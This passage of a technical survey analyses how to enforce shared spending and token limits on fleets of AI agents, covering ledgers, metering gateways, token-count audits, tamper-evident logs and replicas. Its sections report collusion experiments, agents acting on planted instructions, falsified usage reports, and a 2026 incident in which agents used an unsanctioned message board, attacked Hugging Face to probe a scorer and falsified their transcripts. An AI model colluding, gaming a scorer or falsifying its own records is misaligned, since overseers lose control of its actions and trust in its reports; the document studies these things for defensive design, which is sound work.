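In the example, the child can spend at most $10,000. The same subtraction applies to the child's own children, so no agent ever has more room than the one above it. Muruaga states the theorem for "blast radius", meaning the set of resources that an agent could still affect within its remaining budget, but the subtraction works the same way for dollars. Software outside the language model keeps track of the figures. It gave the expected result in all 99 test scenarios, with chains of two to eight steps. The tests check that the code follows the definitions, but they don't show how the design would fare against attackers in real use.

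The theorem covers only a single chain, not siblings. If the parent with $10,000 left creates three children, each inherits $40,000 of consumption and has $10,000 to spend. If the system counts each child separately, they can spend $30,000 between them, which is again n × c. Lowering the ceiling at each step does not fix this. Muruaga suggests a default of 70% of the parent's ceiling, but two children would then have 140% between them.

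The missing condition is a sum over the children. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires, for every parent, that

parent's own cost + sum of the children's budgets ≤ parent's budget.

The parent with $10,000 left could then give its three children $3,000, $3,000 and $4,000. If every agent in the tree obeys this rule and stays within its own budget, the whole tree spends no more than the top agent's budget. Software can check a planned division in one pass through the tree, before any agent starts work.

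Other designs apply the condition while the agents are running. In *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, a child's limit comes out of its parent's remaining budget, and everything the child spends is also debited from the parent. *FactGate* (2026), which limits how much data agents can see, keeps the budget undivided and charges every descendant to one ledger at the top of the tree. That protection covers only a single tree. A principal that starts ten separate trees has ten budgets unless another ledger covers them all, which requires knowing which trees belong to which principal.

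*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) treats a budget as a list of amounts, such as cents and numbers of actions. A child agent's budget must fit within its parent's on every item, so an agent cannot trade unspent money for extra actions. The child's permitted purpose must also fall within the parent's, so an agent that may buy packaging cannot create one that buys advertising.

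According to *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), it is unsettled how a child agent's rule violations should count against a fleet-wide budget, because the answer depends on how an organisation assigns responsibility. A spending limit can avoid this question, because money the child spends has left the company no matter who is to blame, and so belongs in the total.

### Do language models collude?

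The colluders in the purchasing simulation follow a script. *COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether real language models collude when they get the chance. Its agents are supposed to maximise one joint score on tasks such as dividing software jobs among engineers, scheduling patients and supplies in hospitals, or arranging meetings. They discuss their plans over several rounds before each commits to its actions.

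The main experiment tests whether agents collude when two of them have a private channel. In the control condition, all agents talk on one public channel. In the "unprompted" condition, two agents chosen at random also get a private channel, with the same instructions as before and no hint that they should collude. In the "prompted" condition, the instructions tell the pair to maximise their own combined reward. Nakamura and colleagues tested nineteen models this way, with ten random seeds for each.

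They measured actions and conversations separately. An agent's regret is the extra reward it could have had from its best alternative action, with everyone else's actions unchanged. Coalition advantage is the average regret of the other agents minus the average regret of the pair, so it is positive when the pair has lower average regret. Another language model read the conversations and rated the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5. On a sample of 36 transcripts, it agreed with the consensus of human raters about as well as a single human rater did.

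| Change from the control condition | Unprompted | Prompted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models whose coalition advantage rose | 11 of 19 (58%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |
| Models whose collusion rating rose by at least one point | 2 of 19 (11%) | 15 of 19 (79%) |

The 58% figure is weak evidence that the private channel increases advantage. It counts any rise, however small, and about half of the models would show some rise by chance if the channel had no effect. When Nakamura and colleagues compared matched runs across all nineteen models, they found an average rise in unprompted advantage of 0.31, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval −0.52 to 1.19).

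The unprompted collusion rating rose by 0.51 points, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. The rise was statistically significant but small, and some of it may be ordinary teamwork. In one published example of an unprompted private message, an agent tells its partner which task it is taking and proposes that they avoid duplicating work. The private channel changed how the agents talked, but there is no good evidence so far that it generally changed who gained.

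GPT-4.1-mini may be an exception. With fifty seeds instead of ten, it showed a significant rise of 2.18 in unprompted advantage, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. Nakamura and colleagues picked it for the longer test because its effect already looked large, and they call the result exploratory.

Agents that planned to collude often failed to do so, which Nakamura and colleagues call "collusion on paper". Models whose collusion ratings rose more did not gain more advantage; the correlation was slightly negative and not significant. In a separate test with Kimi-K2-Instruct, the colluding pair gained little even when it could act before everyone else. Better actions were available, but the agents didn't take them. A monitor that only reads messages would therefore flag plans that fail.

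Reading the messages can still be useful. In forty matched pairs of runs with prompted colluders, Nakamura and colleagues had a monitor read the private channel and post whatever it flagged on the public one. The colluders' average advantage fell from 3.80 to 0.42. The coalition's membership also mattered. In the hospital task, coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of ordinary departments. The agent that hands out budgets in a purchasing fleet would probably deserve extra attention for the same reason.

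The private channel also has a confound, which Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge. It gives two agents both secrecy and more room to communicate, so either could explain better coordination. Giving the pair an extra channel that everyone can read would help separate the two effects. The experiments also assume that the auditor knows who belongs to the coalition, and most use teams built on a single model and tasks decided in one step. None of them includes a spending limit that the agents could break. They provide evidence about whether agents will coordinate against the group, which became a less hypothetical concern after agents coordinated through a message board in the 2026 Hugging Face incident.

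### Acting alike without contact

In the purchasing fleet, the agents respond to the price alert in the same way without colluding, and the total is the same as if they had agreed on it.

Some evidence suggests that real agents behave this way. Mohammadi analysed 38,452 recorded runs from two public collections of agent tests, τ-bench and AgentDojo. In AgentDojo, agents working on different tasks come across the same planted instruction in a shared resource. On average, 84% of the runs that shared an instruction produced the same external action, and the lowest figure for any instruction was 48%. Actions counted as the same if they fell into the same broad category, such as paying, sending or deleting. The runs were separate and Mohammadi grouped them into fleets only afterwards, so the agents could not conspire.

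A monitor that looks for suspicious messages would find nothing in such a case, because there are none. A shared ledger refuses the sixth $50,000 order whether the agents are colluding or following a planted instruction. Afterwards, the company needs to know which happened so it can decide what to repair. It may have to revoke the credentials of colluding agents, whereas it has to remove a planted instruction from the price list before the agents read it again.

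A common trigger can still push exposure over the limit by making the ledger's charges too low. If fifty agents buy the same goods in a panic and all try to cancel next week, the company will probably recover less than usual on each order. Mohammadi simulated a burst in which average recovery fell from 75% to 25%. Exposure exceeded the limit in 59% of runs, although every ledger entry followed the rules. Raising the charges during the burst helped only if it happened almost immediately. A delay of five steps still left overruns in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten did not help.

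Charging every order at face value removes this risk, since a purchase can't lose more than it cost, but it also blocks a good deal of permitted work. On a mix of refundable and final orders, agents completed 1.8 times as much business under the ledger with separate charges for each type as under a face-value cap.

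## What happens when agents misreport what they used?

A shared ledger keeps the fifty purchasing agents within $250,000 only if its entries are true. Suppose they have spent $200,000 when one of them pays $50,000 for goods that the supplier won't take back. The company has used its whole limit, so the ledger should block every further order. But if the agent reports its own usage, it can falsify the ledger by understating the amount, naming the wrong type of action, claiming a refund that never came, or charging the order to another agent.

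The table shows the ledger after each false report and the maximum real spending if all later orders are final and honestly reported. The figures for the wrong order type are calculated assuming the ledger charges final orders in full and refundable orders at a tenth of their price.

| What the agent reports | Balance in the ledger | Room left in the ledger | Real spending can reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
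| The order cost $5,000 | $205,000 | $45,000 | $295,000 |
| The order was refundable | $205,000 | $45,000 | $295,000 |
| The supplier refunded the order | $200,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 |
| Another agent placed the order | $250,000 | $0 | $250,000 |

False refunds do the most damage when an agent repeats them, because each one restores the balance. An agent that makes ten $50,000 purchases and falsely claims a refund after each has spent $500,000, but the ledger still shows a balance of $200,000. An agent that instead reports a tenth of every amount eventually uses up the balance.

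Charging the order to another agent leaves the company's total correct but breaks the limits on individual agents. If each agent may spend $50,000 a day, the buyer still has its full allowance, while the other agent can't order even though it bought nothing. If the other account belongs to a different company with its own ledger, the order isn't counted in this company's total. Mohammadi's guarantee for the irreversibility budget doesn't cover orders attributed to the wrong workflow, or the mislabelled transfers that pushed the simulated fleet over its limit.

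### Metering at a gateway

The main remedy is to stop relying on the agent's report. The company can put a gateway between the agents and the suppliers, a program that holds the supplier logins and payment credentials and places the orders itself. The gateway gets the amount and type of each order from the request it sends, and identifies the agent by the credentials that agent used. It credits a refund only when the money arrives. This works only if the agents have no other way to buy, such as a company card number saved in a browser.

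Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, describe such a gateway for tokens instead of dollars. It defends against attacks in which text planted in a tool's output makes an agent use far more tokens than its task needs. Trusted software, which they call the Host, divides each task into fixed subtasks and gives each one a token budget. Every call to a language model then passes through the gateway in four stages:

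1. Reservation. The gateway counts the tokens in the request, adds a safety margin and the longest answer the model may write, and reserves that sum from the subtask's budget. It records the reservation before doing anything else.
2. Dispatch. The gateway records that it is about to make the call, and then makes it. If the outcome stays unknown, the reservation remains as a pending liability, and the gateway does not blindly repeat the call.
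3. Settlement. When a usage receipt arrives, the gateway books the actual consumption and returns the rest of the reservation to the subtask. A failed call costs whatever it used.
4. Release. The gateway checks the result and any side effects before the agent gets to see the answer.

Throughout, the accounts must satisfy a conservation equation. If H is the cap for the whole run, then

H = settled use + pending reservations + subtask budgets + unallocated tokens + recovery pool.

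For example, a cap of one million tokens might have 10% set aside for recovery, the share Chen and colleagues used in their tests. A subtask receives 200,000 tokens. Its agent sends a 30,000-token request to a model that may write up to 16,000, so the gateway reserves 46,000, not counting the safety margin. The model then writes only 4,000.

| Step | Settled | Pending | Subtask | Unallocated | Recovery |
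| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The run starts | 0 | 0 | 0 | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| The subtask gets its budget | 0 | 0 | 200,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| The gateway reserves for the call | 0 | 46,000 | 154,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |
| The gateway settles the call | 34,000 | 0 | 166,000 | 700,000 | 100,000 |

Every row adds up to one million, since the gateway only moves tokens between accounts. If the connection drops and no receipt arrives, the 46,000 tokens stay frozen, as in O'Neil's escrow, until the Host finds out what happened. The gateway may also have to hold back later calls.

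The Host gives each subtask its budget only once. An agent can't get a new one by retrying, restarting or taking another name, so it gains nothing by claiming that an attempt failed. An interrupted subtask may draw only on the recovery pool, which is never refilled. In the tests, each run was limited to three recovery attempts.

If no call uses more than its reservation, total use can't exceed H. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude from this guarantee the case in which a receipt shows more use than was reserved. Suppose the gateway reserved 46,000 tokens and the receipt shows 60,000. The extra 14,000 have already been used. The gateway records the breach, stops all further calls and ends the run, but the bound no longer applies to that run. Hidden reasoning tokens that fall outside the output limit would cause this kind of breach, and they also defeated Khan's reservations.

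Chen and colleagues tested the design on 127 customer-service and similar tasks, comparing it with agents that had the same task structure but no budgets or gateway enforcement. In the heaviest attack on tool outputs, the unprotected agents used 912,800 tokens per task on average, and the gateway cut this by 76.9%. Under repeated injections of misleading text, it saved 22.5% at the highest intensity, but task success fell from 57% to 43%. Without an attack, both versions completed 76% of tasks. (These figures are for one of the two models tested, Qwen3.8-Flash.)

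All these attacks target the agent, not the meter. The token counts come from the model providers' own records, and the threat model excludes false metering, a bypassed gateway and a compromised Host. The results are good evidence that the gateway limits consumption when the counts are right, but they can't show whether the counts are right.

### Effects that no gateway records

Chen and colleagues also exclude external side effects that nobody can observe. A purchasing fleet would probably have many. If an agent emails a supplier to ask for 500 units a month, the gateway handles it as an email, but the supplier may treat it as a binding order. A $15,000 order may renew every month for a year under its terms, which commits the company to $180,000 while the ledger shows $15,000. A supplier may also confirm a cancellation on its website and then ship the goods anyway.

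In all of these cases, the event that matters happens in another company's system. The Host checks whether a subtask is finished in the operator's own business records, such as an order's status, but few suppliers would give a customer equally direct access to theirs. Mohammadi treats settlement receipts as the only ground truth about how much money the company recovered, but receipts arrive after the purchase. Until then, the cautious approach is to charge the ledger the maximum that the terms allow.

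Records from a party with different interests are still much more reliable than the agent's own reports. A bank gains nothing by hiding a payment. A supplier wants to be paid in full, so its invoice is unlikely to understate the price unless it is colluding with whoever controls the agent.

### When the meter belongs to the seller

For tokens, there is usually no equivalent of the bank. The model provider both counts the tokens and charges for them, so it gains from a high count. Under a dollar cap, an inflated count makes the fleet reach the cap with less work done, but it doesn't push the fleet over the cap unnoticed, because the company owes the amount billed. Under a token cap, part of the budget goes to tokens that no model generated.

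*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes providers that report more tokens than the model used from those that pad the model's hidden reasoning with useless text. A provider could also add an instruction that makes the model reason at unnecessary length. The token count would then be correct, so an audit of the count alone would not detect the problem.

Even visible text leaves room for false counts, because the same words can be split into tokens in several ways. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, give the example of the answer "Tangier, Morocco", which a model might produce as four tokens and a provider might report as seven. Their auditor needs access to the model's probabilities for each next token. From these it estimates how many tokens the model would use on average for a given text. Let Eᵢ be the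 reported count for answer i minus this estimate. The auditor keeps a score M that starts at 1 and changes with each answer:

Mᵢ = Mᵢ₋₁ × (1 + λEᵢ).

The constant λ sets how strongly each answer counts, and must be small enough to keep the score from going negative. The auditor flags a provider when the score passes 20. With an honest provider, the differences average out to zero, so the score has no tendency to rise, and the probability that it ever passes 20 and causes a false alarm is at most 5%.

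For one Llama model, the researchers set λ to 0.07. If a provider adds three tokens to every answer, the score grows by a factor of 1.21 per answer and, ignoring random variation, passes 20 after 16 answers. With one extra token per answer, it passes 20 after 45. In the experiments, the auditor caught dishonest providers within about 70 answers and raised no false alarms in 150 audits of each honest provider. The providers were simulated, however, and served open models of one to eight billion parameters. A commercial provider would have to give the auditor access to its model, perhaps at a regulator's demand.

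Hidden reasoning is harder to audit because the customer never sees the text. In *CoIn*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose that the provider compute a numerical fingerprint of every hidden token, combine the fingerprints into one short code, and give the code to an auditor. The auditor requests a random sample of fingerprints and checks that they are consistent with the code. This stops a provider from simply reporting a higher token count, but not from inventing filler tokens and fingerprinting those too. So the auditor also uses small neural networks to judge whether the sampled tokens fit the surrounding passage and whether the passage is relevant to the answer.

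When the provider added three fabricated tokens for every real one, the better version of this audit caught 94.7% of the inflated responses on average. When the provider forged 10% of the tokens, it caught 40.1%. Sun and colleagues point out that a provider also gains less from small inflation. That is true for a single response, but 10% on every bill would still add up to a lot of money. Auditing more responses makes detection more likely. If each audit independently has a 40.1% chance of catching inflation, five audits have a 92% chance of catching it at least once. But honest responses sometimes fail too, partly because real reasoning includes passages that contribute nothing to the answer. The network that compares passages with answers misjudged about 12% of the genuine ones. A provider that fails the audit may have to reveal its hidden text to clear itself, and the audit works only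 if the provider cooperates.

Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *Token Inflation* that providers can pass both kinds of audit with inflated counts because they control much of the evidence. They call instead for hardware that attests to what it ran, cryptographic proofs, or a third party that repeats the computation. The 2025 detection rates are therefore best read as results against the tactics the designers tried.

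### Spot checks

A company that has an independent source may still find it too expensive to check every record. If a fraction p of the records is false and the company checks n of them at random, the probability of finding at least one false record is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With 1% false records and 300 checks, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts* (2026) reports a test on 1,000 stored files, ten of them altered, in which random samples of 300 files included at least one altered file 97% of the time. This is slightly above 95% because a sample never contains the same file twice. If only one file is altered, the chance of finding it is 30%, the share of files checked.

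Spot checks are therefore good at finding widespread false reporting but often miss a single large misreport. The company should draw its sample from the bank's list of payments, which shows the full amounts, and check every large payment. Checking the largest entries in the ledger doesn't help, because a $50,000 order reported as $5,000 looks small there.

The purchasing fleet hardly needs sampling. Mohammadi's fifty agents place about 25 orders on an ordinary day, so 300 checks would cover twelve days of purchases. The company can match every order against the bank's records. Sampling makes more sense for calls to language models, which can number in the thousands each day.

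The agent must not know beforehand which records the company will check, or it will lie only in the others. It must also be unable to correct a record unnoticed after learning that the company has picked it. A tamper-evident log would reveal the change. Spot checks happen after the purchase, so they can't enforce a hard limit. They can only expose the agent before it does more damage, or discourage false reports.

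### How large a penalty?

Suppose a false report brings a gain of g and the company catches it with probability p. If caught, whoever made the report loses the gain and pays a penalty F. The expected profit is

(1 − p) × g − p × F,

which is negative only if F is greater than g × (1 − p)/p. If the company catches 5% of false reports, the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain. For an agent that hides $45,000 of a purchase, that means more than $855,000. If the cheat could keep the gain after being caught, the penalty would have to exceed 20 times the gain.

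If an auditor checks every response at the 40.1% detection rate of Sun and colleagues, a penalty of 1.5 times the gain would be enough. If it checks only one response in twenty, it catches about 2% of the inflated ones, and the required penalty rises to about 49 times the gain.

Large penalties also cause problems. If an honest company is wrongly accused in one check in a hundred, a fine of $855,000 costs it an average of $8,550 per record checked. A small company may not have $855,000, in which case the fine deters it only as much as the amount it could pay.

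### Does deterrence work on agents?

The formula assumes a participant that weighs gains against penalties. Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, built this assumption into a fault model. They were designing a backup service in which, for example, students in a dormitory store copies of each other's files. The Byzantine model requires a bound on the number of faulty participants, but here every student could gain by storing less than promised. The BAR model (Byzantine, altruistic, rational) therefore keeps the Byzantine class and divides all other participants into two:

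- Altruistic participants follow the protocol even when cheating would pay.
- Rational participants maximise a known utility function, which covers their costs and benefits, and depart from the protocol only if that leaves them better off.

The backup service tolerates any number of rational participants, but at most (n − 2)/3 of the n participants may be Byzantine, or sixteen out of fifty. The service makes cheating unprofitable partly by collecting evidence. If a participant signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply with the wrong contents, the two messages prove the offence. An agent's signed report of $5,000 and a supplier's signed receipt for $50,000 would prove a false usage report in the same way. Silence is harder to punish, because a third party can't tell whether the participant failed to send a message or the accuser is lying. The other participants respond by refusing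 to serve the silent one.

AI agents probably don't belong in the rational class. Aiyer and colleagues count participants as Byzantine if their utility function is unknown, or if they are rational but collude. *BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* (2024) also restricts "rational" to participants that maximise their direct payoff from the game. A purchasing agent has no bank account, so its principal pays any fine. If the agent dropped a zero when it read an invoice, the fine won't make it read the next one more carefully. If it followed a planted instruction, the gain went to an attacker who pays nothing. Even when Nakamura and colleagues told colluding agents to maximise their own reward, the agents often failed to take better actions that were available. An enforcer should therefore treat the agents themselves as Byzantine.

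Penalties can still influence an agent's principal, who chooses the model, writes its instructions and decides which accounts it can use. After paying for one false report, the principal has good reason to switch models, route orders through a gateway or take away the agent's purchasing rights. Aiyer and colleagues similarly rely on a trusted authority to tie each machine's identity to somebody in the real world, so that fines and contractual penalties can reach the owner. However, they designed their system so that safety and liveness did not depend on these penalties. The same precaution is sensible for agents, because an agent can repeat a false report many times before its principal learns of the first one.

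Deterrence is most promising against model providers, which are companies with a financial interest in the bill. It can also work when several companies share a limit, as long as somebody can trace each agent to its principal and the principal can pay a fine. If all fifty agents belong to one company, a fine would only move money between its own accounts. That company has to rely instead on the gateway and on withdrawing the credentials of any agent whose reports don't match the bank's records.

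## What happens when agents can alter shared records?

Even if a gateway records every order correctly, an attacker can still alter the record afterwards. Suppose the purchasing fleet's ledger contains four orders of $50,000, a total of $200,000, and an attacker gains access to the database behind it. The attacker can then get around the $250,000 limit by altering those entries, without misreporting any purchase.

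| What the attacker does | Total in the ledger afterwards | What prevents or exposes it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overwrites a $50,000 entry with $5,000 | $155,000 | Write permissions prevent it, and a hash chain exposes it |
| Deletes a $50,000 entry | $150,000 | Write permissions prevent it, and a hash chain exposes it |
| Enters its own $50,000 order in another agent's name | $250,000, with the order in the wrong account | Signatures prevent it |
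| Restores an old copy from before the last two orders | $100,000 | Comparison with a newer summary of the log exposes it |
| Shows different ledgers to different replicas | Depends on who asks | Comparing summaries among replicas exposes it |

The simplest defence is to restrict write permissions. The company gives the agents no right to write to the ledger, and lets the gateway add entries but not change or delete them. But somebody has to administer the database, and an agent that obtains the administrator's access can bypass these restrictions. The other defences are meant for that case.

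Each agent can sign its entries with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without an agent's private key can't sign an order as that agent. But signatures don't prevent or reveal deletion, and they stay valid forever. If an attacker replaces the current ledger with this morning's copy, every entry in it still has a genuine signature.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

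A cryptographic hash function H turns any piece of data into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same code. In a hash chain, the code for each entry also covers the code before it:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, entry k).

The latest code is the head of the log, and it depends on every entry so far. If someone changes the second of four entries, the second, third and fourth codes all change.

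An attacker who controls the database can recompute those codes, so the chain is useful only if somebody else has kept an earlier head. The server should sign each new head and send it to other parties. If the server later alters an old entry, it can't produce a log that fits the head it signed. A restored old copy also fails, because it stops before the newest head that other parties hold.

To check a hash chain, an auditor needs every entry between two heads, which can be a lot of data. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, reduced the amount needed by using a Merkle tree. The server hashes each entry, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until only one code, the head, remains. To prove that entry 3 of 8 is in the log, the server sends that entry and three codes: one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together,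 and one for entries 5 to 8 together. The auditor combines them and checks that the result equals the signed head. For a log of 80 million events, such a proof took 3 kilobytes, compared with about 800 megabytes for a hash chain.

The auditor also needs to know that the log has only grown since the last visit. Suppose it had three entries then and has seven now. The server sends five codes: one for entries 1 and 2 together, one each for entries 3 and 4, one for entries 5 and 6 together, and one for entry 7. The auditor recomputes the old head from the first two codes and the new head from all five. If both match the heads the server signed, the first three entries are unchanged.

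These protections work only if someone checks the records. Crosby and Wallach point out that a server can tamper undetected with any entry it knows no one will audit. They assume that the server may be completely dishonest but that at least one auditor is incorruptible. They also require clients to pass each new head to the auditors immediately, because a client that withheld its heads could later help the server rewrite past entries.

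### Two replicas, two balances

Equivocation is harder to notice than an altered entry because each party's log looks fine. Suppose a dishonest server writes the fleet's ledger and sends it to two replicas, A and B, which answer the agents' requests. After 40 entries, the total is $200,000. An agent then buys goods for $50,000, and the server sends A and B different versions of entry 41.

| | Replica A | Replica B |
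| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry 41 | The agent bought goods for $50,000 | The agent cancelled its order |
| Total | $250,000 | $200,000 |
| Head signed by the server | Number 41, code 9c4e | Number 41, code 27b0 |

Each version extends the same first 40 entries, so both replicas' chains pass verification. Replica A refuses all further orders, but replica B approves another $50,000 order, and actual spending reaches $300,000.

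When the replicas exchange heads, they find two different codes for number 41, both with the server's valid signature. An honest server signs only one head for each number, so the two heads prove that the server was dishonest, even to someone who doesn't know which total is correct. Neither replica could have forged the evidence, because neither can sign for the server. A draft standard by Laurie for public logs of website certificates uses the same kind of comparison to catch a log that shows different contents to different people.

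Replicas have to compare hashes, not just the number of entries. Many systems that assume only crashes summarise a replica's state by counting the messages it has received from each sender. Kleppmann and Howard (2020), in *Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases*, show how this fails when one sender gives two replicas different messages with the same sequence number. The counts match, so the replicas don't detect the difference. In Kleppmann and Howard's design, each message contains the hashes of the messages before it. Replicas compare the hashes of their latest messages and request any missing messages until both have the same set.

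A careful server might avoid signing two heads with the same number by showing entry 41 to replica A and entry 43 from a different version of the log to replica B. The replicas can then ask for a proof that the shorter log is the beginning of the longer one, which the server can't give. It may stop responding instead, which is suspicious but doesn't prove anything.

The replicas also need a way to reach each other that the server doesn't control. If all their messages pass through dishonest machines, those machines can block the comparison indefinitely. Even if the comparison runs every hour, replica B may have been approving orders for most of an hour before the conflict is found.

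### Tracing a fault to a machine

Comparing heads can't reveal a server that keeps a single log but approves orders it should refuse. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system that also checks for this. Every machine keeps a hash-chained log of the messages it sends and receives. The sender attaches a signed head to each message and the receiver returns its own, so neither can later deny the exchange.

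Each machine also has several witnesses, other machines that collect its signed heads and check that the heads all belong to one chain. The witnesses regularly fetch the new entries and run a reference copy of the machine's software on the recorded inputs. If the outputs differ from those in the log, the machine has departed from its program, and anyone can repeat the test.

Haeberlen and colleagues illustrate this with a server that has 10 units of storage to lend. It grants 8 units to one client and 5 to another. Each client sees a valid reply, but together the grants exceed the limit. If the server records both grants in one log, the witnesses' replay exposes the fault, because the correct program would have refused one of them. If it keeps a separate log for each client, the comparison of heads exposes the fault. The same checks would expose a server that exceeds a shared budget.

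PeerReview makes two guarantees. First, if a machine breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest machine, every honest machine eventually either has proof against a faulty machine or suspects one permanently. The faulty machine identified may be an accomplice that passed on the effects rather than the machine that started it. Second, no one can ever produce a valid proof of misconduct against an honest machine, and any suspicion against it eventually ends. As in the BAR backup service, a machine that stays silent remains only a suspect, but the others can refuse to deal with it until it answers.

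These guarantees require at least one honest party among each machine and its witnesses. If up to a fraction φ of N machines is faulty, φN witnesses per machine are always enough. With fewer witnesses, chosen at random, the probability that some machine has only faulty ones is about

1 − (1 − φʷ)ᴺ,

where w is the number of witnesses per machine. Suppose a fifth of the machines are faulty and the company accepts a 1% risk. Fifty machines then need six witnesses each instead of ten, and a thousand machines need eight instead of 200. This calculation assumes that witnesses fail independently, which would be a poor assumption if they were all agents running the same model.

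The witnesses must also be able to replay the software exactly. That is realistic for a program that adds up orders, but a language model can answer the same request differently each time. The company can therefore use this method to check the ledger server, but probably not to check an agent's decision to buy.

For a spending cap, PeerReview's biggest limitation is that it detects a fault only after the fault has affected an honest machine. If witnesses audit the server every hour and it wrongly approves a $50,000 order each minute, the fleet can spend $3 million before the first audit. Haeberlen and colleagues say that accountability alone isn't enough when a fault can't be undone, such as when a cash machine pays out money. A binding purchase order is similarly hard to undo.

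### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents falsified parts of their own records during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

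OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them communicated through an unsanctioned message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 then joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended and were looking for other ways to get a passing score. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

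The agents believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check how they had reached their answers, which gave them a reason to falsify the transcripts. OpenAI had apparently not implemented such a check. The investigators reviewed about 1,300 transcripts and found clear evidence in at least 96, or about 7%, of falsified entries that misrepresented what the agent had done. All the cases they found were small tests and easy to spot. At least a fifth of the agents in the dataset expressed a clear interest in tampering.

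Other agents wanted to remove entries already in their transcripts. Some found they could edit copies of the logs in their own environment, but one reasoned that these were "Not source of truth". The investigators saw no successful change to the authoritative transcripts after the fact, though they can't rule one out. They reached a similar conclusion about the message board, where some agents tried to edit or delete messages. So the agents were more successful at adding false content to a record than at changing existing entries.

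This distinction affects how to design an enforcer. If OpenAI had stored the transcripts in a Merkle tree and published every head, the 96 transcripts would still have passed every check, because the false entries were already false when they were recorded.

The 7% figure covers only transcripts found by searching for agents that had taken part in the intrusion or used the message board. Most of the agents in the evaluation had done neither, so 7% is not a general rate of falsification. The true share within the sample could also be higher, since well-made forgeries are hard to find.

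The investigation had other limitations, which Wijk and colleagues describe in some detail:

- They spent six days at OpenAI. Earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems were outside their scope.
- They estimate that their transcripts cover a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the main period. Most transcripts lack small parts.
- They relied heavily on AI agents to read the material. Those agents made errors and ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. The investigators noticed no lies in the analysis but aren't confident that they would have.
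- OpenAI could redact non-public information. The investigators say that, apart from redactions they point out, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but they did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

The headline counts seem fairly reliable because the investigators had the message board's contents and could trace a sample of messages back to the transcripts. Their explanation of why the agents acted as they did is less certain because it depends more on what the AI analysts selected and summarised.

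### What a signed log proves

Suppose an agent pays $50,000 and signs an entry that reads "I paid $5,000". A tamper-evident log can prove that someone with the agent's key signed the entry, that it came between entries 40 and 42, and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the amount is correct. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious client can put garbage into the log. Haeberlen and colleagues give the example of a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale, which can only be disproved with data from another station or a satellite image. To check a purchase, the company needs the bank's record.

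An auditor can verify that no entry has disappeared from the log, but not that the log is complete, because an order that the agent never entered leaves no gap in the numbering. A signature identifies a key, so if three agents share one key, the auditor can't tell from the log which of them signed.

Signed entries still make spot checks more reliable, because an agent that gives the ledger one figure and the auditor another leaves proof of the contradiction.

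The log is therefore most useful when the gateway or the supplier writes the entries. An entry written by the agent is reliable only as a record of what the agent claimed. The same is true of an entry written by software that the agent can tamper with, even if the software signs it.

### Which rules survive without coordination?

Logs and witnesses expose an overspend after it happens. Preventing one may require the replicas to consult each other before each purchase, depending on the rule. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) gives an exact test for this, called invariant confluence. In the test, two replicas start from the same valid state and work separately, each making only changes that keep its own copy valid. The rule is invariant-confluent for those changes if merging the two copies always gives a valid state.

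For a spending cap B, let S be the shared total, and let u and v be purchases that two replicas approve at the same time. Confluence would require that

if S + u ≤ B and S + v ≤ B, then S + u + v ≤ B.

Suppose S is $200,000, u is $30,000 and v is $40,000. One replica calculates a total of $230,000 and the other calculates $240,000, so both approve. The merged total is $270,000, which breaks the limit even though both replicas are honest and added correctly.

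The answer depends on both the rule and the type of change. The table shows how some of Bailis and colleagues' results apply to the purchasing fleet.

| Rule | Change | Invariant-confluent? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The total stays at or below $250,000 | Adding purchases | No |
| The total stays at or below $250,000 | Subtracting refunds | Yes |
| No single order exceeds $50,000 | Adding orders | Yes |
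| Every order number is unique | Agents choose the numbers | No |
| Every order number is unique | Each replica assigns numbers from its own range | Yes |
| Every order names a supplier on the approved list | Adding orders or suppliers | Yes |
| Every order names a supplier on the approved list | Removing suppliers | No |

The size check on single orders passes the test because merging two lists of small orders can't create a large one. But the same check allowed the fleet to spend ten times its limit. Refunds pass because they only lower the total, though this assumes the refunds are real.

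Bailis and colleagues prove that replicas can keep a rule without coordination if and only if the rule is invariant-confluent. Each replica can then decide from its own data without waiting for another, always answer requests, and eventually reach the same state as the rest. The proof assumes that replicas follow the protocol.
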